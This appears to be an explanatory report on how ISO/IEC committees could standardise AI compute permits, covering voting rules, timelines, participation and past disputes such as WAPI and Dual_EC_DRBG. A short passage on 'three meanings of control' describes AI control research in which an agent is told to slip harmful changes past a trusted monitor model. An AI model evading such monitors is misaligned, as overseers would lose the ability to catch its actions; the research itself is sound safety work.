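# ISO/IEC standards for AI control and compute permits: how they are made and what they can require

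## What ISO/IEC standards and compute permits are

An ISO/IEC standard is a voluntary technical document that national standards bodies agree on under the joint rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A compute permit authorises its holder to use up to a stated amount of computing power to train or run artificial intelligence (AI), for a stated purpose and time and under stated conditions. A number of ISO/IEC standards on AI already exist, while compute permits are mostly a proposal. A permit does little unless somebody can measure the computing power and check the conditions, preferably in the same way in every country. Standards bodies routinely develop common methods for this kind of measuring and checking.

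### The organisations

ISO was founded in 1947 and is based in Geneva. It brings together experts from more than 170 countries, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*, a catalogue page from the standards seller iTeh Standards. The IEC is older and covers electrical and electronic technology. Information technology falls within both fields, so the two run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025), they use it to develop the information technology standards that apply across domains rather than to a single industry.

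JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees, including SC 42 for AI, which it resolved to create in 2017 and which first met in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's tasks are to lead the joint committee's programme on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, in fields such as medicine and railways. It has five working groups and shares several more with other committees, including ISO's committee on conformity assessment. Another subcommittee, SC 27, handles security. DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 "Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection"* lists its five working groups, which include one for cryptography and one for security evaluation and testing. SC 27 matters to compute permits because recording how much computing a company has done, so that the company cannot falsify the record, is a security problem.

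Each member country of these committees has one vote, cast by its national body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States, DIN represents Germany and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) represents China. Company engineers, academics and officials take part as experts through their national bodies. Some outside organisations have liaison status, which lets them contribute but not vote. According to ISO, SC 42's liaisons include the European Commission, the OECD and MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks.

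### What a standard is, and why it is voluntary

The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) defines standards as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. ISO has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. A company breaks no ISO rule by ignoring ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI within an organisation.

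A standard can become a requirement for a company when a legislature refers to it in a law, a government department buys only from firms that meet it, or a customer writes it into a contract. The ICC recommends all three. It is a business organisation with an interest in the matter, since its members would prefer governments to cite existing standards rather than write their own technical rules. Even so, it accepts that standards "cannot extend regulation" and do not replace governments. A standard could describe in great detail how to run a permit system, but only a government, or a body to which governments have given the power, can make it unlawful to train a model without a permit.

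Standards also differ in what they cover. A vocabulary standard, such as ISO/IEC 22989 for AI, defines terms that other standards use. A management system standard deals with how an organisation sets policy, manages risk and improves. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI, and a firm can meet it without any of its models reaching a particular level of safety.

Some standards set requirements for a product or process itself. ISO/IEC 19790, for example, sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds secret keys and encrypts data. A companion standard sets the test requirements. Technical interface standards let equipment from different makers work together. One of these, the Trusted Platform Module library, is on ISO's list of IT security standards. It specifies the data structures and commands of a security component that can sign statements about the state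 of its computer.

A call for "an ISO standard on compute" could mean any of these types, and the choice would matter a lot for a standard on compute permits. A vocabulary could define what counts as "training". A management system standard could require a data-centre company to keep records and appoint a responsible person, but specifying how accurate the measurement has to be would take a product requirement. Chips that report their own use to an authority would need an agreed message format, which is an interface.

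Conformity assessment is the work of showing that a requirement is met, through testing, inspection, audit or certification. It always applies to a specific object, such as an organisation, product, process or data centre, so a certificate for a company's management system is not evidence about any particular model. ISO does not issue certificates. A developer that wants one for ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body, whose auditors examine the developer's records and interview its staff. To reassure buyers, an authoritative body, typically a national one, accredits certification bodies and laboratories by confirming that they are competent. SC 42 has also published a standard that sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

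### Three meanings of "control"

Auditors, engineers and AI safety researchers use the word "control" for different things. Suppose, for example, that a company lets an AI agent write software and install it on the company's servers.

For an auditor working with ISO/IEC 42001, a control is a measure an organisation adopts to deal with a risk. An organisation might require its staff to assess an AI agent's likely effects on people before they use it; the ICC gives such impact assessments as an example of a control. These controls are largely procedures and documents, and they work by changing what staff do.

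An engineer is more likely to care about controllability, a property of the system. A system is controllable if a person or another agent outside it can observe what it is doing, intervene partway through and take over. SC 42 has also published a document on the controllability of automated AI systems.

Researchers in AI control assume that a model might be working against the people who oversee it, and they look for safeguards that would hold even then. For example, they might have a second model, weaker but more trusted, read every change the agent proposes and pass the suspicious ones to a human. They would then instruct the agent to slip something harmful past these checks and count how often it succeeded. The assumption matters because an agent with a stop button that works every time can still do damage if nobody notices what it is doing.

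No title in ISO's catalogue of SC 42's work mentions this last problem. The closest items are probably a project on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), which had barely begun in June 2026, and a guidance document on human oversight, which had reached its final draft.

A compute permit restricts the developer, not the model, so it is not control in any of these senses. A training permit does this before the model exists.

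### Compute permits

Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A permit for training would naturally limit the total number of operations, which depends on the number of chips $n$, the operations $r$ that each chip actually performs per second, and the time $t$ in seconds:

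$$C = n \times r \times t$$

As a hypothetical but plausible example, 10,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second would perform $8.64 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

Suppose a developer wants to do this training run and asks an authority for permission to use up to $10^{26}$ FLOP at a named data centre within six months. The authority agrees, on condition that the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The data-centre operator sees the permit before handing over the machines, and an inspector later compares the operator's records with the limit. If training goes slowly and the machines are kept running, the developer reaches the limit after about 116 days and then has to stop or apply again.

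The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the position of the United Nations, describes a similar but milder scheme. A developer notifies its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider confirms the notification before giving access to large-scale resources. The scheme would at first cover only large training runs, to spare smaller organisations. A notification is weaker than a permit because the government does not have to approve the run, but the Board thinks the arrangement could lead to licensing, with developers registering before they get access. Export controls, which some countries already apply to key hardware, mainly restrict who may have the chips, whereas a compute permit would limit how much computing the holder does with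 them.

Concerns about AI centre on models, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for regulating compute, partly because the alternatives are weak. Even developers find it hard to verify many properties of their own models, and data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Compute is physical, so an authority can withhold it. It is also detectable, because the largest projects need big clusters of chips, often in data centres. Inspectors can measure it, for example from operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Few firms supply it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

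The TSMC figure supports the case less directly, because it concerns manufacture, while the permit system described above would depend on the companies that own data centres. The Board says that only a small number of companies have the computing power to develop frontier AI, but it gives no figure. Growth also makes it hard to set a lasting threshold. Doubling every six months is a factor of four in a year and 64 in three years, so a threshold that catches only the very largest runs today would, if the trend held, soon catch much more ordinary ones unless somebody kept revising it.

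The Board acknowledges that developers can evade permits by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, and that smugglers can divert chips before they reach a monitored site. Rival states would not trust each other's records, so checking compliance between them would need hardware that can detect and respond to tampering. Experts disagree widely about whether such hardware is feasible. The most optimistic estimate the Board reports is that it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it cannot be done. A government can begin with audits and self-reporting for companies on its own territory, and the case for permits looks much stronger there than between rival states.

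### Whether a permit standard exists

On 22 June 2026, ISO's public lists of AI and IT security work showed no ISO/IEC project on compute permits. The AI list is the full catalogue of SC 42's standards and projects. Most of the standards on the security list belong to SC 27, but the list includes very few of SC 27's early-stage projects, so it could be missing a new one.

More recent proposals appear in a monthly listing that ISO and IEC publish with the International Telecommunication Union (ANSI, 2026). The August 2026 issue includes two SC 27 proposals on which national bodies were voting or had just voted, one on social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and one on the security of edge computing (processing data close to where it arises) (ISO, 2026). It lists no SC 42 proposal at that stage. A project on the subject could still exist in another committee or have been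 proposed since. JTC 1 has separate subcommittees for cloud computing (SC 38) and data centres (SC 39), and either could plausibly take it up. JTC 1 also scheduled a survey of its committees and national bodies about future work for 29 June to 21 August 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

Several existing projects are related to compute permits, but judging by their titles, none deals with how much compute a developer may use or who may authorise it. As of June 2026, SC 42 had a final draft on logging by AI systems, a draft framework for designing conformity assessment schemes, and a newly approved project on the data that an AI incident report should contain. It had also published an overview of machine learning computing devices and guidance on making training more efficient, so it has already dealt with compute as an engineering matter. Related security work included a draft on confidential computing,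 a technique that protects data while a computer is processing it, and a published standard on monitoring hardware to assess its security. A permit system could draw on most of these projects.

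## How a proposal becomes an ISO/IEC standard

A country that wanted SC 42 to write a standard on compute permits would have to take its proposal through a fixed series of drafts and votes. The rules are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), a single edition for both organisations that was published on 1 July 2026 and took effect on 5 October. It replaced the 2024 edition and three supplements containing ISO's, the IEC's and JTC 1's own variations, so SC 42 no longer has separate JTC 1 rules to follow.

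ISO (2026) told its members in a circular that some of the changes start later. Committees have until April 2027 to assign every active project to a working group, the experts who write the text. A new system for reviewing published standards begins in May 2027.

### Getting a project approved

A committee can begin with an optional preliminary work item, which it adopts by a simple majority of the P-members voting. This gives members time to study a subject that is too immature for target dates, or to prepare a first draft. The committee cannot set up a new working group for it, and ISO cancels the item if it has not become a formal proposal within 24 months. Chips that report their own use and resist tampering would be a natural candidate, since experts disagree widely about whether anyone can build them.

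The formal process starts with a new work item proposal. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the proposal can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, an outside organisation with the highest grade of liaison status, or the management boards or chief executives of ISO and the IEC. An AI company or research institute cannot submit one itself, so it would normally have to persuade its national body to submit one.

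The proposer writes a title and scope, nominates a project leader and attaches a draft or at least an outline. It also has to explain why the market needs the standard, list related standards and laws, explain any overlap with existing work and identify who would be affected. The Directives suggest further supporting material, such as a statement of whether regulators are meant to cite the standard and how it relates to public policy. A proposal for a standard on permits would almost have to include that statement.

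One example of a proposal is ANSI's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024) for ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing schemes for checking AI systems. It went out to SC 42's members on 28 June 2024 with a one-sentence scope. Its justification was that certification bodies had begun to certify companies' management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, but there was no international guidance on certifying AI systems themselves. ANSI, which also runs SC 42's secretariat, named five bodies to work with and described the benefits for eight groups, from large companies to non-governmental organisations, using almost the same words for several of them.

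The proposal came with a 38-page draft, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), which was already in its fifth version. The proposed project leader worked at DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body. ANSI planned to have a committee draft by 30 October 2025, an enquiry draft by 31 July 2026 and a published standard by 30 July 2027.

P-members vote on a proposal by correspondence. They have 12 weeks, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the ballot after consulting the proposer and ISO. At least two-thirds of those voting must be in favour. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without a written reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether a reason is good.

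The committee also needs experts to do the work. In a committee with 16 or fewer P-members, at least four must nominate experts. In a committee with 17 or more, such as SC 42, the minimum is five. Only countries that voted for the proposal count towards this minimum. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer can ask for another four-week ballot to find more.

A committee can also ask for an exception when only a few countries have the relevant knowledge, but ISO's technical management board, which oversees the committees, does not grant these automatically. In June 2026 it refused one for a standard on the safety of low-pressure die-casting machines, according to *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Ohde, 2026), a report on the meeting by Japan's board member. The main manufacturers were in China, Germany, Italy and Japan, but few of those countries had committed experts.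 Proposers of a standard on chip-level metering could face the same problem, because few countries make advanced chips.

National bodies that lose a vote can appeal within eight weeks, but only on a question of principle or because a draft might damage the reputation of ISO or the IEC. Drafting continues during an appeal. In early 2026 the Australian and Canadian bodies appealed against a proposed guideline on managing risks and opportunities, which they thought would duplicate or contradict the existing standard ISO 31000. According to Ohde, the board saw its job as deciding whether the appeals had sufficient grounds, and did not judge the proposal's merits. It let the project go ahead and told the working group to address the comments about overlap.

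The global relevance requirement in the ISO/IEC Directives might be a more serious obstacle for compute permits. Before starting, a committee has to consider whether one solution could work in the major markets. It can include options to accommodate legitimate differences between countries, including in their laws. If no worldwide solution is feasible even then, the project should not go ahead as an International Standard. A method for counting FLOP would probably pass this test, but rules about who issues permits and on what grounds might well fail it.

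### Drafting and consensus

Once members approve a proposal, ISO registers the project and a working group prepares a working draft. P-members appoint the group's experts, who act in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. This stage has no fixed length and ends when the group agrees on a text that is ready for the whole committee.

Voting on 42007 closed on 24 September 2024. At a meeting in Versailles on 11 October, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to develop it in a joint working group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. ISO/IEC registered the project on 14 November 2024. The group started with a 38-page draft but took another year to produce a committee draft. ISO/IEC opened the consultation on that draft on 20 November 2025, three weeks behind ANSI's plan.

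A committee draft goes to all the committee's members for comment, normally for eight weeks and at most 16. The committee has to respond to every comment. It can then circulate revised drafts until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus or the committee gives up. If the working group already agrees, the chair can skip this stage and no longer needs a committee decision to do so.

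Consensus here means general agreement with no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair and secretariat decide whether opposition is sustained in this sense. If it is, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can go ahead if they fail. If there is doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter.

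Delay can also end a project. Every project has 36 months from its entry in the work programme to reach the approval stage, where the final vote takes place, and ISO automatically cancels any project that misses this deadline. ISO also cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the deadline. For an International Standard, a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Until October 2026, a proposer instead chose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months, and ISO used that choice to set deadlines for the enquiry draft and for publication. ANSI's plan for 42007 allowed about 33 months from registration to publication, which fits only the longest of those tracks.

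ISO calls the new timeline stricter, and it does remove the choice of three tracks. But the 36-month limit runs only until a project reaches the approval stage, while the old deadlines ran to publication, so a slow project may have slightly more time than before.

### The enquiry vote

The enquiry draft, or DIS (Draft International Standard), is the first text on which every national body can vote, including those outside the committee. Voting lasts 12 weeks. Let $y_P$ and $n_P$ be the votes for and against from the committee's P-members, and let $y$ and $n$ be the votes for and against from all national bodies, P-members included. Under the ISO/IEC Directives the draft passes if

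$$\frac{y_P}{y_P+n_P} \ge \frac{2}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n}{y+n} \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

Suppose 45 P-members vote yes or no and no other national body does. Two-thirds of 45 is 30, so the first condition requires at least 30 votes in favour. A quarter of 45 is 11.25, so the second allows at most 11 votes against. The draft therefore needs 34 votes in favour, and 12 countries can block it.

Abstentions make blocking easier because they aren't counted. If 15 of the 45 P-members abstain, eight votes against out of the remaining 30 are enough. Votes in favour from national bodies outside the committee make blocking harder. If the P-members split 30 to 15 and another 15 national bodies vote in favour, exactly a quarter of the 60 votes are against, and the draft passes.

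The proposal vote has no one-quarter limit on votes against. A permit standard could therefore be approved as a project by 30 votes to 15, then fail two years later with every country voting the same way. A proposer would be wise to seek three-quarters support from the start.

A national body that votes against an enquiry draft must give technical reasons, or ISO ignores the vote. If the reasons are not clearly technical, the committee manager has to raise this with the national body, and the management board deals with any remaining disagreement. A government that disliked compute permits for political reasons would need a technical objection for its negative vote to count. It would probably find one, because many questions about measurement are still open.

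The committee's next step depends on the result:

- If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO can publish it without a final vote.
- If it passes but needs technical changes, it becomes a final draft or goes through one more enquiry vote of eight weeks.
- If it fails, the chair can send a revised version to another eight-week vote, return it to the committee for comments, or turn it into a draft technical specification, a less demanding type of document. The committee can also cancel the project.

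ISO/IEC's catalogue lists 42007 at the enquiry stage. DIN's edition of the enquiry draft is dated August 2026, and DIN took comments from the German public until 3 November, which suggests that the enquiry began at about the time ANSI had planned. If international voting also closed in about early November, and every later step takes as long as the rules allow, the standard would be published in August 2027, very close to the original target. If the draft passes without technical changes, the standard could appear months earlier.

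SC 42's standard for AI certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, is one example of the steps from enquiry vote to publication. ISO/IEC recorded on 17 October 2024 that the draft had passed its enquiry vote and would go forward as a final draft. The published standard is dated 2025.

### When two committees share a project

Compute permits involve AI, security and data centres, so two or more committees might well want to share the work. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, they can form a joint working group, with one committee responsible for its administration. All the committees must reach consensus on the committee draft. If they belong to the same organisation, it holds a single enquiry vote. If they are split between ISO and the IEC, each organisation holds its own vote. If the draft passes in only one organisation, that organisation can publish it alone in exceptional cases.

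In June 2026, ISO changed how it counts a shared vote. Ohde explains that previously only the lead committee's P-members counted towards the two-thirds majority. Votes from the other committee's members counted only towards the one-quarter limit. ISO now pools the P-members of all the committees involved and counts each country once.

With this change, a draft that the partner committee strongly supports can now pass even if the lead committee is divided. Suppose that the lead committee's 24 P-members vote 15 to 9 in favour, which is 62.5%, and the 16 countries that are P-members of only the partner committee vote 15 to 1. Under the old count, the draft fails because the lead committee falls short of two-thirds. Under the new count, it passes by 30 to 10, with exactly a quarter of the votes against.

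P-members of the partner committees will also have a duty to vote, but only once ISO has updated its voting system. Each country still has a single vote, so its experts on AI and, say, security have to agree on a national position. It is less clear how the new count applies to 42007, because CASCO is a policy committee, not an ordinary technical one.

### Final vote, publication and review

The final draft, or FDIS, goes to all national bodies within 12 weeks for a six-week vote. The conditions for approval are the same as at the enquiry stage, but nobody can make technical changes any more. ISO keeps the comments for the next review. If the vote fails, the committee can submit a modified draft, publish the text as a technical specification or cancel the project. If it succeeds, ISO corrects any errors and publishes the standard within six weeks.

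Under the system that begins in May 2027, each standard has a "stability date", and users can expect the text to stay the same until then. For a first edition, that date is at most five years away. Before it arrives, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years, and a committee can confirm the same text any number of times.

Members can propose a change before that date, but a revision is a new project with its own drafts, votes and 36-month limit. An amendment goes through the same stages, though only the amended part is open for comment.

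### Quicker documents

ISO and the IEC also publish documents that need fewer votes. The technical specification is probably the most useful of these for compute permits, because it is meant for subjects still under development and can contain requirements. It starts with the same proposal vote as a full standard, including the minimum number of experts, but after the working draft it needs only one eight-week ballot. ISO/IEC (2026) held such a ballot from 27 March to 22 May on a guide to assessing how organisations govern their information technology.

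A technical specification needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and the one-quarter limit does not apply. In the earlier example, 30 votes to 15 would be enough. The committee can later convert the specification into an International Standard if two-thirds of the P-members voting agree and the text passes the usual stages.

A publicly available specification (PAS) is for urgent market needs. A simple majority of P-members can start one and a simple majority can approve it, again in an eight-week ballot, but the working group needs the same minimum number of participating countries. If 45 votes were cast, 23 in favour would be enough. In return for this low threshold, the document expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Committees used to be able to turn a failed enquiry draft into a PAS, but ISO has removed that option.

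Technical reports also need only a simple majority. They cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so they are useful for permits only as background.

An International Workshop Agreement needs no country vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, any organisation can propose a workshop and register for it, and the participants agree on the text. AI developers and safety researchers could take part without going through a national body. But the management board must approve the workshop first, and the organisers must announce it at least 90 days ahead. Approval can be slow. Ohde reports that Kenya's standards body submitted a proposal in October 2025 and got approval in June 2026, after a split postal vote and a March meeting that had to postpone much of its business. The agreement lapses after six years at most, like a PAS.

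The fastest route to a full International Standard is to adopt a text that another organisation has already published. The 2026 Directives replace the old fast-track procedure and a separate JTC 1 procedure for outside specifications with a single adoption process. A P-member, the secretariat or a senior liaison organisation can propose the text if its owner agrees. The committee then holds a four-week ballot on whether to proceed. If two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, the text goes to the ordinary 12-week enquiry vote. An industry consortium can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter" and offer its own documents, but this adds an eight-week ballot.

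Adoption leaves little room for negotiation. If the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends. The document can then enter the regular process, unless its owner has ruled that out. So the route suits an industry specification that companies already use, and it gives the people who wrote the specification a large advantage.

### When a permit standard could appear

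The table gives rough dates for a proposal that SC 42's members receive at the start of January 2027, assuming that every vote succeeds the first time. For the two specifications, the earlier date allows six months for drafting and the later date allows 12, which is about how long the 42007 group took to reach a committee draft. The fast International Standard also allows six months for drafting and skips the committee draft. The last column applies the trend described earlier, in which the compute used to train frontier models doubles every six months.

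| Route | Possible publication | Training compute compared with January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of an existing text | Summer 2027 | 2 times |
| Publicly available specification | January to July 2028 | 4 to 8 times |
| Technical specification | May to December 2028 | 6 to 14 times |
| International Standard, fast | October 2028 | 11 times |
| International Standard, at the planned pace of 42007 | February 2030 | about 70 times |
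| International Standard, at the latest date the rules allow | Autumn 2031 | about 800 times |

The first date is the least realistic because it requires a finished specification for compute permits that its owner is willing to hand over. If a consortium spent a year writing one, adoption would take until the summer of 2028 and save little time compared with a technical specification. The last row assumes a full 12-month extension, and its projection deserves little weight because the trend would have to hold for almost five more years.

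February 2030 is probably the best single guess for a full standard, though that may be optimistic. Work on 42007 started with a long text on a fairly uncontroversial subject. A permit standard would start with much less agreement and might need a preliminary work item, which could take up to two more years. A government that wants to issue permits before 2028 will have to write its own measurement rules or borrow them from elsewhere.

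A technical specification looks like the most sensible first step. It could appear in 2028, it can contain requirements, and 12 votes against out of 45 could not block it. The committee could convert it to an International Standard once inspectors had some experience with it. A PAS would be slightly quicker, but one that passed by 23 votes to 22 would carry little authority with the governments that opposed it.

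None of these routes suits a fixed compute threshold, which would need repeated revision. At the current rate, training compute would grow about a thousandfold during the five years that the committee could leave a first edition unchanged.

The ISO/IEC Directives offer two ways to update such details more often. The management board can appoint a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes, or the committee can publish the standard as a database and vote on changes to individual entries. A method for counting FLOP should last much longer than any particular limit, so it could go in the main text. The limits could go in a document or database updated in one of these ways, or governments could set them in their own permit rules.

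## Who writes the standards, and disputes over security standards

Countries appoint the experts who write ISO/IEC standards, then vote on the drafts. A national body usually chooses its experts through a domestic "mirror committee", which also decides how the country will vote. ISO does not pay these experts, so their employers generally cover their time and travel. A convenor runs each working group, and an editor drafts the text and proposes an answer to every comment.

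Most people who attend meetings of SC 27, the security subcommittee, come from industry, according to Newcastle University's *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016), a trip report by a member of the UK delegation. Few academics go, mainly because two overseas trips a year are expensive. The delegate's university paid because British universities had begun to get credit for research that affects industry and society. The delegate first presented J-PAKE, a method for setting up an encrypted connection from a shared password, to the subcommittee in April 2014 and expected to see it in a published standard in 2017.

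China's mirror committee for SC 42 is much larger than most countries could manage. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended its three-day meeting in December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), written by a European standards expert posted to China. Staff from Alibaba Cloud presented a proposed Chinese standard on the risks of generative AI. They had based its framework on an SC 42 specification on the same subject, which China leads and to which they also contribute. Many participants wanted to publish the Chinese version first. Alibaba Cloud's expert said the technical content of the ISO text was unlikely to apply directly in China, so China may use a different standard at home from the one it is leading internationally.

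### SC 42's members and leaders

SC 42 has 49 P-members and 26 observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts take part, and in September 2025 the committee had 61 active projects and 40 published documents. It has grown quickly from the 31 P-members ISO counted in December 2020. The hosts of the April 2026 plenary expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), so perhaps half of the 75 members and observers took part.

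The business plan lists 19 leadership posts, including those in groups that SC 42 shares with other committees. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. Six other countries, including China, have one each. The American posts include the chair and the committee manager.

China convenes Working Group 5, which covers computational approaches and the computational characteristics of AI systems. A proposal to standardise how FLOP are counted would probably go to this group. SESEC reports that by December 2025 China also convened Working Group 2, on data, although the business plan lists an American convenor in September. More than 100 of SC 42's experts, about one in eight, are Chinese. They led its specification on controllability and its overview of machine learning computing devices, and they are leading its guidance on making training more efficient.

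Chinese officials claim a much broader role. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the country's market regulator led 29 general standards and coordinated work on another 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The article does not list the standards. SESEC counts only 11 that Chinese experts have led or are leading in SC 42, so most of the others presumably come from other committees.

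### Arguments about legitimacy

The main argument for the legitimacy of the process is that Rwanda's vote counts as much as the United States'. Committees must also seek consensus before voting, and national bodies can collect public comments, as Germany's did on the draft of ISO/IEC 42007. Open conflict seems rare in SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats unanimity as the default and notes only the exceptions.

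Critics can reply that equal votes don't give countries equal influence over the drafts they vote on. China has enough experts to send nine to each of SC 42's 11 active working groups, including the joint ones, while a country with two experts has to ignore most of the work. A third of SC 42's members are developing countries, but the only ones with a leadership post are South Africa and, if it counts as developing, China. Many national bodies also lack the expertise to judge every proposal, so they abstain or approve by default.

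Industry has a lot of influence because national standards bodies depend on it for expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, warns that this dependence could lead to industry capture. It is hard to tell how far this has gone in SC 42, because the business plan does not break down the 800 experts by employer.

Civil society has a small formal presence. In June 2026, ISO listed 29 outside organisations in liaison with SC 42. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law clearly represent consumers, workers and civil society. The Partnership on AI includes some non-profit groups alongside companies. Most of the others are industry associations, technical bodies or intergovernmental organisations, and none specialises in catastrophic risks from AI.

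The policy brief also criticises the paywall. ISO and the IEC sell their standards, so a researcher or small charity may have to pay to read a text that affects the public. The income makes the two bodies less dependent on a few governments or large companies, but it does little to help someone who wants to check what an auditor is supposed to do.

SC 42's leaders say they are making participation easier. About half of the roughly 250 people at a typical plenary attend online. The leaders also say their outreach led the OECD to propose a project, which the committee adopted. ISO has made "All voices heard" an objective of its 2030 strategy, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), and SC 27 is the only ISO committee with a plan to increase women's participation. At the Singapore plenary, ISO held a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries.

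These measures lower the cost of attending, but an expert still needs an employer who will pay for months of reading drafts and writing comments. The business plan mentions "call fatigue" as a problem of the committee's growth, and it probably affects small delegations most.

### Bringing in the AI safety institutes

As a remedy, the policy brief proposes involving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. These institutes have technical staff, represent the public and do not rely on selling standards for income. The brief suggests three possible memberships and rates each one.

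| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

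A small group of like-minded governments could agree quickly and revise its standards often, but China and other countries outside the group might reject them. SC 42 has the broadest membership and is the slowest. Working Group 5's plan puts a "potential AGI related topic" at least five years away. Adding China to the small group is a compromise, but according to the brief, it would need strong political backing.

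The ratings are judgements, and SC 42's low score for expertise is debatable. The brief scores it low because its members are general standards organisations, but the experts those members appoint do the technical work. In SC 42, an institute could only advise its national body or get one of its staff appointed to a working group.

The three arrangements can coexist. The Seoul signatories could write a method for counting compute and then offer it to SC 42 for adoption. But China would then have little room to change a text it had no part in writing. Involving China earlier would be better for anything meant to bind both countries.

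Since the brief appeared, two of the best-known institutes have changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Among countries with such an institute, Singapore is the clearest example of one shaping SC 42's work. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, but it is unclear how much its safety institute contributed. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore say the proposal builds on testing tools from IMDA, a government agency, and mention the institute only as part of the country's wider AI policy.

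### WAPI

Some governments would not trust the security mechanism in a standard on compute permits, or the country behind the mechanism. Adding more experts cannot solve this problem, which ISO and IEC committees have dealt with at least three times.

In the early 2000s China developed its own security system for wireless networks, called WAPI, as an alternative to 802.11i, the Wi-Fi security standard from the IEEE, a US-based professional association of engineers. WAPI used a Chinese cipher, SMS4, whose design was secret. China planned to make foreign companies that wanted to use WAPI work with one of 11 Chinese firms, according to Ellinger (2006), but it postponed the policy after the US State Department objected.

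China submitted WAPI for a fast-track vote in October 2005, and ISO put 802.11i to a parallel vote. Voting closed in March 2006. InformationWeek reported from leaked documents that 22% of members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. China had declassified SMS4 in January, when voting was well under way. According to Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO*, most members trusted the IEEE, whereas WAPI came from a closed process in China and was incompatible with 802.11i.

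The Chinese group behind WAPI called the result unacceptable. It said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled national bodies and blamed Intel for dominating the process, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. It also accused its opponents of "dirty tricks", but the Mail & Guardian noted that it gave no details. ISO published 802.11i in July 2006. China kept promoting WAPI and said it would use the standard at home.

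Two years later, the China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008) argued for making WAPI a stand-alone standard. China resubmitted WAPI in October 2009 and won a majority in a ballot in January 2010, according to the Linux Wireless wiki. The American and British bodies led the opposition, objecting that a separate standard would diverge from the IEEE's work, on which ISO/IEC bases its own Wi-Fi standard. ISO/IEC was still using the IEEE's work when Stanley (2022), who chaired the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, answered Chinese comments on the final draft of a new edition.

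### Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. According to Newcastle University, delegates from the US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed it for ISO/IEC 18031, and the committee included it in the 2005 edition. Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin write in *A Statement on Standardization* that the US standards agency, NIST, also standardised it.

The generator uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a whole number but practically impossible to work backwards. Its secret state is a number $s$. At each step it outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of $sQ$, then uses a coordinate of $sP$ as its next state. Someone who sees the output should not be able to find $s$. But suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

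$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP.$$

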